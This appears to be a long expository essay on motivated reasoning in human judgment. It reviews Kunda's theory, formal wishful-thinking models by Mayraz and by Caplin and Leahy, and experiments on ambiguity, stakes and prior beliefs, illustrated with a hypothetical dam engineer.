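The 1989 experiments by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg come close to this test. People presumably wanted to be above average just as much when the experimenters defined the traits for them, but they flattered themselves less. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) later argued that self-serving definitions of success are crucial to people's inflated opinions of themselves. They cite a survey in which 94 percent of college professors said their work was above average.

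A simple calculation shows how much freedom a loose definition can give. Suppose that a professor's work has four parts, such as teaching, research, supervision and administration, and that doing well at one says nothing about the others. If everyone has to define good work by the same part, half of the professors are in the upper half. If each can choose, a professor lacks a flattering definition only if she is in the lower half on all four parts, which has a chance of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The other 15/16, about 94 percent, can truthfully say that they are above average at what they think matters. The match with the survey is a coincidence, and the four parts of a real job are unlikely to be independent. But professors in the lower half on every part would still have no definition that helped them.

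Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, applied the idea to judgments in general. He distinguished factors people think they should consider from factors they want to consider but know they shouldn't. He proposed that the improper factors have more influence when the proper ones are ambiguous, or "elastic", and two studies in different settings supported this. The results also suggested that people were justifying their judgments to themselves, as Kunda's theory requires.

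In the engineer's case, the improper factor is her bonus. Suppose she starts from a consultant's report that exactly 10 percent of similar dams have a defective foundation. After a high pressure reading with a likelihood ratio of 4, she should put the chance of a defect at 31 percent. If the report instead gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, she can start from 5 percent and reach 17 percent, while a colleague who hopes to find a danger can start from 15 percent and reach 41 percent, and neither contradicts the report.

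Vagueness can also help people mislead themselves about their own behaviour. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments in which people were told to do a dot-tracking task as fast as possible. Some were told that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. People who deliberately change their speed to get a flattering result learn nothing about their intelligence, so they can feel flattered only if they treat their speed as something they merely observed. Sloman and colleagues expected people to do this only if their circumstances were imprecise enough to allow it. They found self-deception when the feedback on performance used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. The result did not depend on how diagnostic the feedback was.

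People can know an exact probability and still be free to interpret it. In 1951, Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a mixed pack. More of them expected a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one, even though they knew the proportion of pictures in the pack. Kunda suggests that in most experiments of this kind, the wish may have changed how people interpreted the probability without changing their estimate of it. If two people agree on 60 percent, one can call it "slightly likely" and the other "somewhat likely". Arrowood and Ross (1966) found some support for this. On a six-point scale, people who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test rated themselves more likely to have to take it than less prepared people did. But the two groups did not differ in the percentage they gave for people in their situation generally.

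Some of these effects could come from what people report rather than what they believe, because vagueness also makes it easier to mislead others. In the four experiments in *Stretching the Truth*, people with private, uncertain information had a motive to misrepresent it. The values they reported depended on how elastic the information was, not just on what paid best, so the limits on what people will say resemble the limits on what they can believe.

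Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, provide better evidence that beliefs change. Their experiments used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The dictator could choose a fairly equal division or an unfair one that gave the recipient less and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery. Some dictators knew that the lottery had a 50 percent chance of paying out. Others faced the same odds but did not know them.

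People usually dislike unknown odds, but dictators in the dictator game chose the unfair division more often when the odds were unknown. They also overestimated how much the recipient would get on average, which made the unfair choice look kinder. Dictators did this even when they could earn money for accurate estimates, according to an earlier version of the work, Haisley and Weber's *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005). If they had only been making excuses to the experimenters, the payments should have given them a reason to stop.

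The extra unfairness disappeared when the dictators had already taken a negative view of unknown odds, before they had anything to justify. They could then no longer treat the same odds as good news for the recipient. They could still gain from being unfair, so the change is hard to explain as a compromise between unchanged wishes. Their earlier answers may have given them a new wish to be consistent, but if that wish works by ruling out convenient arguments, it is close to being a plausibility constraint.

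### Scarce evidence and ambiguous evidence

These experiments show that people are more biased when they have more freedom to interpret the evidence. But Kunda's reading of a 1988 experiment by Omoto and Borgida suggests that people need not be most biased when they have hardly any evidence.

In the experiment, white men learned a little about a white woman whom they expected either to date or to meet only briefly. In earlier studies, people had liked someone better if they expected to date them. The men expecting a date in this experiment did not rate the woman higher on likability or any other measure. They did pay more attention to the information about her, so they seem to have cared what she was like. But the earlier studies had supplied rich descriptions, while these men learned only her preferences for things such as food and colours. Kunda concluded that a wish biases an impression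 only when the information is rich enough to support a justification.

A simple calculation supports this reading. Suppose the engineer starts at even odds and has one reassuring and one alarming study, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If she finds a reason to discard the alarming one, her confidence in safety rises from 50 to 67 percent. With five studies on each side, discarding all five alarming ones would raise it to 97 percent. But she has to find a fault in each study she discards, and if all ten are beyond dispute, she stays at 50 percent. Selective scrutiny can therefore shift beliefs most when evidence is both plentiful and ambiguous.

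The experiment is weaker support than the arithmetic. It found no difference, but it may have missed a small one. The men may also have paid attention because they wanted to know what the woman was really like, without strongly wanting to like her. Kunda was also comparing separate studies, which differed in their procedures as well as in how much people knew. Omoto and Borgida's study alone can't show that a richer description would have produced the missing bias.

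In the same study, White men who expected to date a Black woman rated her less favourably than those who expected a brief meeting, even though the study supplied so little information. Kunda suggests that the men may have differed in how willing they were to express prejudice, in which case the ratings don't show what they believed. Alternatively, the men may have used stereotypes as evidence because the experimenters had supplied so little.

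The dictator game is a more serious problem for the idea that scarce evidence leaves no room for bias. Economists call a lottery ambiguous when people don't know its odds, but in the sense used here the dictators' evidence was mainly scarce, because they had almost nothing to interpret. Their estimates were still biased. The two tasks may differ in what counts as a reasonable answer when a person knows nothing. If a man knows only a woman's favourite colour, the obvious neutral answer is that she is probably about as likable as anyone else. When the odds are unknown, no fact contradicts a dictator who hopes the lottery is generous. This explanation is only a guess, because 50 percent may be just as obvious a neutral answer for a lottery.

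Unknown odds may not make people more biased than known ones. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) studied a similar question using donations in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*. In a bachelor's thesis comparing the two lines of work, Muharam writes that Garcia et al. did not find the difference between known and unknown odds that Haisley and Weber had found.

The example of the engineer's ten dams suggests how these results may fit together. None of the dams had failed, so she had little direct evidence, and that evidence alone left her only a choice between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior. Most of her freedom to believe what she wanted came from other evidence, such as the records of dams with other designs, because its relevance was open to dispute. When direct evidence is scarce, a person has to rely on her prior, and how far she can bias it depends on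 how much disputable evidence she can draw on.

A proper test would vary the amount of evidence and its ambiguity separately. People could read five or fifty facts about a future partner or opponent, with the facts either plain or open to interpretation. If Kunda is right, fifty ambiguous facts should produce the most bias, and five uninformative ones almost none. If having fewer facts increases bias by itself, the person's future partners and opponents should disagree more after five facts than after fifty, even when the facts are plain.

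### When contrary evidence piles up

Ambiguous evidence should protect a belief only up to a point, because a person who keeps making excuses eventually needs implausible ones. Suppose one pressure gauge in five is faulty, and faults occur independently. If one gauge shows high pressure under a dam, the engineer can reasonably wonder whether it is broken. The chance that any three particular gauges are all faulty is (1/5)³, or 0.8 percent, and for five it is 0.03 percent. By the fifth high reading, an observer would find it hard to believe that all the gauges were faulty.

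Bad news about a preferred candidate should lower a voter's opinion of that candidate, but studies shortly before *The affective tipping point* (Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, 2010) had found voters becoming more supportive. Redlawsk and colleagues reasoned that if this doesn't go on forever, voters must reach a point where they start to update more accurately. They found such a point in their experiment, which showed that even voters who began by defending their candidate were not immune to contrary information.

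The rise in support before the tipping point is harder to reconcile with the plausibility constraint than the fall after it. Excuses can lead voters to disregard bad news, but that alone wouldn't increase their support. They could become more supportive only if, while answering the bad news, they also thought of new reasons to like the candidate. Guess and Coppock found no such backlash in their experiments on the death penalty. A voter who has just chosen a candidate may feel more need to defend the choice than someone reading about deterrence. Still, the two results together make the initial rise less certain than the eventual fall.

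It is also unclear what causes the tipping. Redlawsk and colleagues found that voters became more anxious as they approached the tipping point. They suggest a link with the theory of affective intelligence, according to which anxiety makes people rely less on habits such as party loyalty and pay more attention to new information. Anxiety would then lead people to change their minds by making them examine the evidence more carefully. On Kunda's account, people change their minds because they can no longer justify the conclusion they prefer, and the anxiety might be a result of that. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by making some voters anxious without giving them more bad news. Emmerson (2006), in *The Tipping Point*, describes a simulated presidential primary with the necessary manipulations, which varied both the voters' anxiety and the amount of information that conflicted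 with their preferences.

If people reach the tipping point when they run out of excuses, it should depend on which excuses they have. The engineer's chance of being right fell so quickly because she could be right only if every gauge had a separate fault. Suppose she learns that all the gauges came from one manufacturer, and that 2 percent of its batches are badly calibrated and read high. A bad batch is a poor explanation for one high reading, since a single faulty gauge is ten times as likely. But it explains three high readings better than three separate faults do, and it is no less plausible after the fifth high reading than after the third.

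## How much bias the models predict and the experiments find

The gauges show when the engineer can no longer justify the estimate she wants, but not how much her bonus shifts her estimate while she still can. Economists have proposed formulas that calculate what probability a biased person would believe, given the unbiased probability and the person's stake in the outcome. Experimenters have tested some of the predictions with small sums of money and mild electric shocks.

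### Payoffs that act like evidence

One of the simplest formulas comes from the economist Guy Mayraz. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, proposed that people form beliefs as if the fact that an outcome would be good for them were evidence that it will happen. For each possible state of the world,

believed probability ∝ fair probability × e^(ψu)

The fair probability is the probability the person would give a state if she did not care which state was true. The payoff *u* is how good that state would be for her, and ψ is the strength of her wishful thinking. ψ is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for people with no bias. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must then be scaled to add up to 1.

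Suppose the client will drill into the foundation before the dam opens, and the engineer gets her bonus only if the drilling finds no defect. Dividing the formula for a sound foundation by the formula for a defective one gives

believed odds of a sound foundation = fair odds × e^(ψ × difference in payoff)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, except that the last term represents her wish instead of a likelihood ratio. If that term equals 3, the bonus shifts her belief as much as a reassuring test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would.

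The exponential follows from Mayraz's assumptions that a wish changes the relative odds of two states only through the difference between their payoffs, and that small differences have small effects. Suppose state A is better than B by *x*, and B is better than C by *y*. If the wish multiplies the odds of A against B by *g*(*x*), and those of B against C by *g*(*y*), it must multiply the odds of A against C by *g*(*x*) × *g*(*y*). But A is better than C by *x* + *y*, so *g*(*x* + *y*) must equal *g*(*x*) × *g*(*y*). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are e^(ψx), where ψ is a constant, and the function that is always zero.

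The table shows what a factor of 3 would do, though the number is only an illustration.

| Fair probability | Believed by someone who hopes it is true | Believed by someone who hopes it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

When a fair reading of the evidence gives a probability of 50 percent, two people with opposite wishes end up 50 percentage points apart. When it gives 1 percent, they end up less than 3 points apart, but one still believes the event is almost nine times as likely as the other does. For the engineer to believe 0.5 percent when a fair reading gives 2 percent, her wish would have to divide the odds of failure by about 4.

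Doubling the difference in payoff squares the factor. A factor of 3 becomes 9, which would turn 50 percent into 90 or 10 percent. Oddly, fining the engineer if the dam fails would lower her estimate of the danger even further, because she would have another reason to hope that it stands. Mayraz uses the same reasoning to explain why harsher sentences seem to deter crime less than a greater chance of arrest. A longer sentence makes an optimistic criminal wish more strongly to escape arrest, so arrest seems less likely to him. By contrast, a reward for accuracy would not change the engineer's bias in this model unless it led her to gather better information.

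The drilling matters in this example because it makes the bonus depend on whether the foundation is sound. If the engineer got the bonus for any low estimate, it would add the same amount to her payoff whether or not the foundation was sound, and the formula would predict no bias from it. Kunda's theory would still predict some bias, because the bonus would give her a directional goal even if it gave her no reason to hope that the foundation was sound.

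### Why uncertainty has such a large effect

Many estimates concern a quantity that can take a range of values, such as a price. Suppose a farmer's fair beliefs about the price of wheat follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each extra pound on the price adds *a* to her payoff. Multiplying her fair beliefs by the payoff term gives

exp(−(*x* − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(ψ*ax*) ∝ exp(−(*x* − μ − ψ*a*σ²)²/2σ²)

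Expanding the square on the right shows that the result is a bell curve of the same width, with its mean moved by ψ*a*σ². Because the shift is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift. If the farmer's fair expectation is £10,000 with a standard deviation of £1,000, and her wish raises it to £10,200, then with a standard deviation of £2,000 the same wish would raise it to £10,800. The shift is larger because a wider curve has more probability on very high prices, where the payoff term is largest.

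Better information therefore reduces the bias even if the wish stays just as strong. The average of four independent, equally uncertain readings has a quarter of the variance of one reading, so someone who relies on four readings should show a quarter as much bias as someone who relies on one.

The formula treats uncertainty the same way whether people have few facts or dispute the facts they have. It therefore allows for bias when evidence is scarce. This fits the behavior of the dictators in the experiment with unknown odds, who judged those odds in their own favor, better than it fits Kunda's reading of the dating experiment.

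### Weighing comfort against the evidence

Mayraz's formula describes a bias without explaining why people have it. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) explains it by assuming that people get some of their happiness from what they believe and therefore interpret information optimistically. The surer the engineer is of getting her bonus, the more she enjoys looking forward to it. She still doesn't become certain, because believing something that conflicts with the evidence carries a penalty.

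In an earlier draft, Caplin and Leahy (2016) made this cost depend on how easily evidence would expose the chosen belief as false. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and the fair probabilities. Let *p* be the fair probability that the foundation is sound, *q* the probability the engineer chooses to believe, and *u* how much better off she would be if it were sound. She chooses *q* to maximise

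*qu* − (1/θ)[*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

where a larger θ means that she finds it easier to fool herself. At the best choice, believing a little more strongly would add as much cost as pleasure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*u* = (1/θ)[ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

and therefore

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × e^(θu)

This is Mayraz's formula for the odds, with θ in place of ψ.

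Both models leave little room for bias when the evidence is clear. If bias can shift the odds by a factor of 3, an unbiased estimate of 99 percent can only become 99.7 or 97 percent. The shift in percentage points is largest when the welcome outcome is somewhat less likely than not. An unbiased estimate of 37 percent becomes 63 percent, so the person comes to think the outcome more likely than not. Caplin and Leahy expect the most wishful thinking where a lot is at stake and experience is a poor guide, as when people value a house or save for retirement.

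The derivation above applies the cost to the engineer's final belief, which Caplin and Leahy treat as an alternative. Their main version applies it to her interpretation of each new piece of evidence, and this changes what happens when ambiguous evidence accumulates. Suppose she starts at even odds and reads two reports that have no real bearing on the foundation. Her wish is strong enough to turn 50 percent into 75 percent. If the cost applies to her final belief, she stays at 75 percent after the second report, because the fair figure is still 50. If it applies to each interpretation, she can read the second report as reassuring too, and solving their equations puts her at about 85 percent. A colleague with the opposite wish would then be at about 15 percent after reading the same two reports.

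Their model also suggests how a bonus for a conclusion could bias a belief, because people in the model form beliefs that suit the action they take. A bonus for approving the dam gives the engineer a reason to approve it, and once she has, she would suffer if it failed. She then has a reason to believe that the dam is safe, even though the bonus didn't depend on its safety.

Both models multiply the odds by the same factor at every probability, but this result depends on how they measure the cost of departing from the fair probabilities. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, proved that people lean towards pleasant outcomes under a much wider class of costs. The size of the bias can differ greatly between these costs, especially for rare events. One of their examples uses squared differences between the chosen and fair probabilities. Under this cost, a wish strong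 enough to lower a fair 50 percent to 25 percent lowers a fair 1 percent to 0.01 percent, whereas the constant factor would lower it to 0.3 percent. Under some costs, people can rule out an unwelcome state altogether. Measuring bias about even chances is therefore not enough to predict bias about a rare disaster.

### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested whether people believe things because they would profit if those things were true. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. For each of 12 price charts, they predicted the price on day 100 and rated their confidence. The charts came from real share prices, but Mayraz presented them as wheat prices and scaled them to lie between £4,000 and £16,000.

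In half the sessions, students played "Farmers", who had grown wheat for £4,000 and would sell it at the day-100 price. In the other half, they played "Bakers", who would buy wheat at that price to make bread they had already sold for £16,000. In most sessions, students earned £1 for every £1,000 of this imaginary profit, based on one randomly chosen chart. They also earned up to £1, £2 or £5 for an accurate prediction. Farmers and Bakers saw the same charts and had the same reason to be accurate, and their self-image did not depend on the price of wheat. Without wishful thinking, the two groups' predictions should have differed only by chance.

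Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average, with a standard error of £123. These figures exclude 13 students who admitted to deliberately reporting something other than their best guess. Including them lowers the gap to £390, as one would expect if some were hedging. A cautious Farmer might predict a low price to win the accuracy bonus if the wheat sold badly.

| Condition | Farmers' predictions minus Bakers' |
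|---|---|
| Charts that students felt surer about | £269 |
| Charts that students felt less sure about | £635 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £1 | £298 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £2 | £569 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £5 | £645 |
| 50p per £1,000 of profit | £260 |
| £1 per £1,000 of profit | £495 |

The gap was more than twice as large for the more uncertain charts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A statistical model in which the bias grew with the variance also fitted the predictions slightly better than one with a constant bias.

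Larger accuracy bonuses did not reduce the gap. Mayraz was testing Brunnermeier and Parker's Optimal Expectations theory, in which people balance the pleasure of hope against the losses from acting on false beliefs. The theory predicted that multiplying the accuracy bonus by five would cut the bias to a fifth, and the data were clearly inconsistent with that. The gap appeared to grow with the larger bonus, but this could be due to chance, which could also have hidden a modest decrease.

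Halving what students could gain from the price roughly halved the gap, as Mayraz's formula predicts. But only 24 students in the analysis had the lower stakes, and the estimate of their gap was too uncertain to rule out that stakes make no difference.

The gap was larger among more confident students (£628) than among less confident ones (£276), although the evidence for that difference was weaker. If the gap had arisen because some students thought the prices unpredictable and entered a number they liked, it should have been largest among the least confident students.

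The overall bias was modest. The £452 gap was about 4 percent of the possible price range and was worth 45p to a student in the standard sessions. If each group accounted for half the gap, a Farmer's expectation was £226 too high. If the Farmer's fair beliefs had a standard deviation of £1,000, that shift would raise the chance the Farmer assigned to a price above the fair expectation from 50 to 59 percent. The wish would have multiplied those odds by about 1.4, well below the illustrative factor of 3.

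### Shocks, losses and patterns that are hard to see

Mayraz studied students who hoped for gains. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) reports four experiments, with 1,116 participants, on people who feared something.

In each experiment, people had to say which of two patterns they had seen, such as stripes tilted left or right. When one of the patterns appeared, there was a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money a few seconds later. People's answers did not affect this risk, and they could earn money by answering correctly, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The pattern that carried the risk changed during the experiment, so a general habit of answering "left" could not explain the results.

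Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by how much more often people correctly identified the harmless pattern than the dangerous one. They also varied how ambiguous the evidence was by making the patterns easier or harder to tell apart.

| Task | People | Threat | Bias in percentage points | Extra bias for harder patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One striped pattern, flashed briefly | 60 | Electric shock | 4 | 2.6 per level of difficulty |
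| One striped pattern, flashed briefly | 221 | Loss of money | 17 | 9.2 for the harder of two levels |
| Eight striped patterns in a row | 426 | Loss of money | 4.4 | 2.3 for the harder half |
| 100 dots, mostly red or mostly blue | 409 | Loss of money | 8.5 | 1.2 per level of difficulty |

Across all four, people correctly identified 78.0 percent of harmless patterns and 69.7 percent of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. The effect varied so much between tasks that Engelmann and colleagues doubt it can predict the bias in any particular real situation.

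In the second experiment, people seem to have leaned towards the harmless answer when a loss was possible. Accuracy was 71.2 percent when there was no threat, but when a loss was possible it was 60.3 percent for dangerous patterns and 77.0 percent for harmless ones. Carelessness caused by fear could explain the lower accuracy for dangerous patterns, but not the higher accuracy for harmless ones. The bias was 8.3 points both among people who later showed that they had understood the rules and among those who had not, which suggests that it did not come from a mistaken belief that their answers could prevent the loss.

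Before seeing the results, Engelmann and colleagues had a model that predicted

bias = 2σ*qZ*/(*M* + 2λ)

Here *Z* is the harm from the shock or loss, *q* is the chance that it follows the dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person dreads it. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and λ is larger when the evidence is clearer. The bias should grow with the harm and shrink with clearer evidence or a larger prize. Only the prediction about clearer evidence held in every experiment.

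The second experiment made some losses 10p and others £5. Average anxiety about losing money was 3.39 on a five-point scale for the smaller loss and 4.15 for the larger, so people noticed the difference. But the bias rose by only about 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of about 6. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Mayraz's formula, in which payoffs are sums of money. If a 10p loss multiplied the odds by 1.1, a loss 50 times as large should multiply them by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

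Prizes for accuracy had no clear effect on the overall bias in any of the four experiments. In the second, for example, the bias was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. People tried harder for the larger prizes, taking longer to answer and reporting more concentration. But each pattern appeared for only 0.15 seconds, and concentrating harder after it had gone couldn't give them any more information about it.

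The dots, by contrast, stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Asked afterwards, 53 percent said they had never counted, 38 percent said they had sometimes, and 9 percent said they always had. When the prize was large, those who sometimes counted took about a third longer and became more accurate and less biased. Those who never counted remained as biased as before. People chose for themselves whether to count, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that money reduces bias by leading people to get better evidence, rather than by making them less inclined to fool themselves. A reward for accuracy would help the engineer if it paid for another borehole, but perhaps not if she had only the same ambiguous readings to look at.

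Engelmann and colleagues revised their model to fit these results. In the new version, people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit, but not beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit, but a bigger threat doesn't change it. This resembles Kunda's suggestion that the available beliefs determine how large a bias can be.

### Where no bias appeared

Other experiments have found less bias. Engelmann and colleagues report that Barron (2021) found no difference in how people updated on good and bad news about their chances of winning a monetary prize. They also report that Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three estimation tasks, and that larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce it.

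One possible explanation is that people distort their beliefs more to escape fear than to enjoy hope. The bias disappeared when later pattern experiments tested monetary gains. That agrees with Barron but not with Mayraz, whose Farmers and Bakers hoped for profits. The task may also matter, since a price chart is more open to interpretation than a tilted pattern. If fear is the stronger motive, the engineer's fear of having approved a dangerous dam may bias her more than the hope of a bonus.

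### Stake size compared with ambiguity

The models predict that bias grows with both the stake and the uncertainty. The experiments support the second prediction much better than the first.

| Change | What the models predict | Price charts | Dangerous patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less clear evidence | More bias | Bias more than doubled | More bias in all four experiments |
| Larger stake | More bias | Bias about doubled when the stake doubled, but this could be chance | Little change when the loss was 50 times as large |
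| More pay for accuracy | No change (Mayraz) or less bias (Optimal Expectations) | No decrease | Less bias only among some people who could count |

Mayraz cites an experiment that does favour an effect of the stake. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), people deceived themselves more when more money depended on the outcome. But this is a single result, whereas the effect of ambiguity appeared with charts, stripes and dots, and in the earlier experiments on vague feedback and elastic facts.

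These results don't show that large stakes have little effect. Mayraz calls the sums in his experiment "relatively trivial", and the largest loss that Engelmann and colleagues tested was £5. A bias that barely changes between 10p and £5 could still grow when a person's career is at stake. That person may also have years to find reasons for the belief that suits her, while the people looking at stripes had a few seconds.

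The models don't solve this problem, because their predictions depend on how much extra money matters to people. If each extra pound matters as much as the last, the models predict that a large enough sum would make almost anyone nearly certain of whatever they want to be true. That is implausible, so either extra money must add less and less to the strength of the wish, or the bias must level off, as it does in the revised model of Engelmann and colleagues. Experiments with stakes of no more than £5 can't show where either happens.

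High stakes also give people a reason to find out more. Mayraz points out that this reduces the bias only if good information is available, and suggests checking whether informed experts agree. If they still disagree after studying all the available evidence, the remaining uncertainty allows wishful thinking, however serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

Enke and colleagues (2021) offered people up to a month's salary for correct answers on several well-known reasoning problems. People worked harder but did no better. A comparable test of wishful thinking would have Farmers and Bakers gain or lose a month's salary depending on the price of wheat, and compare their predictions with those of students playing for a few pounds.

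## Telling a motive from a difference in prior belief

Mayraz's Farmers and Bakers had no reason to hold different beliefs about wheat, so the gap between their predictions was evidence that their wishes had influenced those predictions. Outside the laboratory, people who want different things usually believe different things too. The engineer may have joined the project because she already thought the design was good, and a colleague with no bonus may have spent his career repairing dams that leaked. If she estimates a lower danger than he does, their backgrounds, rather than her bonus, could explain the whole difference.

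### Two inspectors and one report

Suppose two inspectors, Ada and Ben, have no stake in the dam, and both think there is a 50 percent chance that its foundation is sound. A testing firm then reports that it is sound. They agree that a competent firm would report that a foundation is sound for 90 percent of sound foundations and 10 percent of defective ones, and that an incompetent firm would do so half the time, whether or not the foundation is sound. But Ada has worked with this firm and is 90 percent sure it is competent, while Ben once saw it botch a survey and puts the chance at 10 percent.

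For Ada, the probability of getting this report is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the foundation is sound, and

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if it is defective.

For Ada, the likelihood ratio is about 6, which raises her estimate from 50 to 86 percent. For Ben, the two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46, so the ratio is about 1.2 and his estimate rises only to 54 percent. Ada and Ben agreed before reading the report but were 32 percentage points apart afterwards. Neither wanted a particular answer, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

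They could even move in opposite directions. Suppose Ben believes that firms like this one mostly issue reassuring reports when a client has something to hide, so that 80 percent of defective dams get such a report, compared with 60 percent of sound ones. The report would then lower his estimate that the dam is sound from 50 to 43 percent.

Prior beliefs can also affect how people judge the quality of research. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both give the firm a 50 percent chance of being competent, but Ada starts out 80 percent sure the foundation is sound and Ben only 20 percent sure. Given what Ada believes about the dam, a competent firm had a 74 percent chance of reporting a sound foundation and an incompetent one had a 50 percent chance. The report should therefore raise her confidence in the firm to 60 percent. Given what Ben believes, a competent firm had only a 26 percent chance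 of reporting this, so his confidence should fall to 34 percent. Their ratings of the firm's work would show much the same pattern as Lord, Ross and Lepper saw in their students' ratings of research on the death penalty.

### The objection and Kunda's reply

Critics raised this objection in the 1970s, including the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross in 1975. Kunda considered it the most damaging criticism of the motivational view. Psychologists came to call explanations based on wishes "hot" and those based on expectations "cold". Some theorists, including Tetlock and Levi in 1982, thought researchers could not decide between the two by experiment, at least for how people explain successes and failures.

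Kunda accepted that prior beliefs could explain many individual findings. In a 1965 study by Kassarjian and Cohen, for example, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did. The smokers may have wanted to disbelieve it, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it.

In two experiments from the 1980s, researchers told some students that they had an enzyme deficiency, which the researchers had made up. These students rated the deficiency less serious, and the test for it less accurate, than did students who were told they did not have it. But students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, and a student who is confident of her health has the same reason to doubt a bad test result as Ben has to doubt the firm. Kunda concluded that prior beliefs could explain the studies of how people judge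 scientific evidence, taken as a group. But she pointed out that the few researchers who had tried to rule out prior beliefs, as she had with the men in her caffeine study, got similar results.

Her best argument was that some experimenters had assigned people's goals at random. In the history trivia game, for instance, the experimenters decided who would play with the man and who would play against him. Both groups should have started with the same average beliefs about trivia players, and learning that a man will be your opponent is no evidence of how much history he knows. Yet his future opponents thought less of his ability than his future partners did. This argument still holds, and it applies equally to Mayraz's price charts and to the patterns that carried a risk of an electric shock.

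She also drew on research into bodily arousal. Daryl Bem had proposed a cold explanation for why people's attitudes change in experiments where they agree to say something they don't believe. He thought people don't know their own attitudes very well, so they work them out from what they have just said, as an onlooker would. This wouldn't require them to feel tense. But Zanna and Cooper found in 1974 that attitudes changed less when people could blame their tension on something else, and Cooper, Zanna and Taves found in 1978 that people who had taken a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes.

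These results are good evidence against Bem's explanation as a complete account of those experiments, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of judgment. Kunda suspected that arousal matters most when people have no obvious reason to be worried, and that someone who has just learned she has a deadly disease doesn't need a racing heart to know that she is concerned. The engineer knows she has a bonus at stake, so measuring her pulse might reveal little about why she chose 0.5 percent.

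Kunda ended the reply by arguing that the motivational account was simpler, an advantage the critics had claimed for the cold account. Once some experiments had shown that motives affect reasoning, a single motivational process could explain a wide range of findings, whereas the cold account needed a new assumption about people's prior beliefs for almost every study, often without evidence.

That is a good reason to reject the claim that motives never matter, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a motive explains a particular disagreement. If both motives and prior beliefs can cause people to disagree, neither explanation requires us to assume a new kind of cause. An engineer who has worked on a dam for years plausibly believes different things about it from one who hasn't.

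### Why random assignment is not always enough

The objection came up again in research on politics as the observational equivalence problem, a term Hutmacher and colleagues credit to Druckman and McGrath (2019). Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations, so more data of the same kind cannot favour one over the other. Political opinions are especially prone to this problem because partisans usually already believe what they want to be true. When a Democrat accepts a study that favours gun control and a Republican rejects it, the study fits both the Democrat's wishes and her expectations.

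Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that randomly assigning which study people read often fails to separate a motive from a difference in prior belief. They discuss two common designs. In outcome switching, people read about identical research methods, but some read a conclusion that suits their politics and others read the opposite conclusion. In party cues, people read identical information, but the experimenters vary whether a friendly or an unfriendly source endorses it.

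Both designs show that the switch changed how people judged the material. They show that a motive was responsible only if the switch affected those judgments through the motive alone, a requirement called excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate it. Switching the conclusion also changes how plausible the study seems, as it did for Ada and Ben when they started with different beliefs about the foundation. Switching the source changes how far people trust the information, and a difference in trust was enough to separate the two inspectors by 32 points.

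A bonus could violate excludability too. If the client offers the engineer money for opening on time, she might reasonably infer that he has seen the foundation surveys and is confident about them. Her estimate would then fall because of that inference, not because she wanted the money. The client could avoid this by choosing at random which engineers get a bonus and telling them so.

*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites both papers to argue that earlier research does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. That view is compatible with Kunda's theory, which requires only that wishes sometimes bias reasoning.

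### Measuring wishes and beliefs separately

If wishes and prior beliefs usually agree, researchers can look for people whose wishes and beliefs conflict. One person may think a gun law would reduce crime but oppose it because she values the right to own a gun. Another may support the law for moral reasons while doubting that it would reduce crime much. A study finding that the law reduces crime would fit the first person's beliefs and the second person's wishes.

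Celniker and Ditto (2024) used this idea in four studies with 4,010 participants, reported in *Of preferences and priors*. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people first reported whether they supported a policy and, separately, whether they thought it was effective. They then rated the quality of the methods in an invented study of the policy. Some already knew the study's result, while others rated the methods before learning it.

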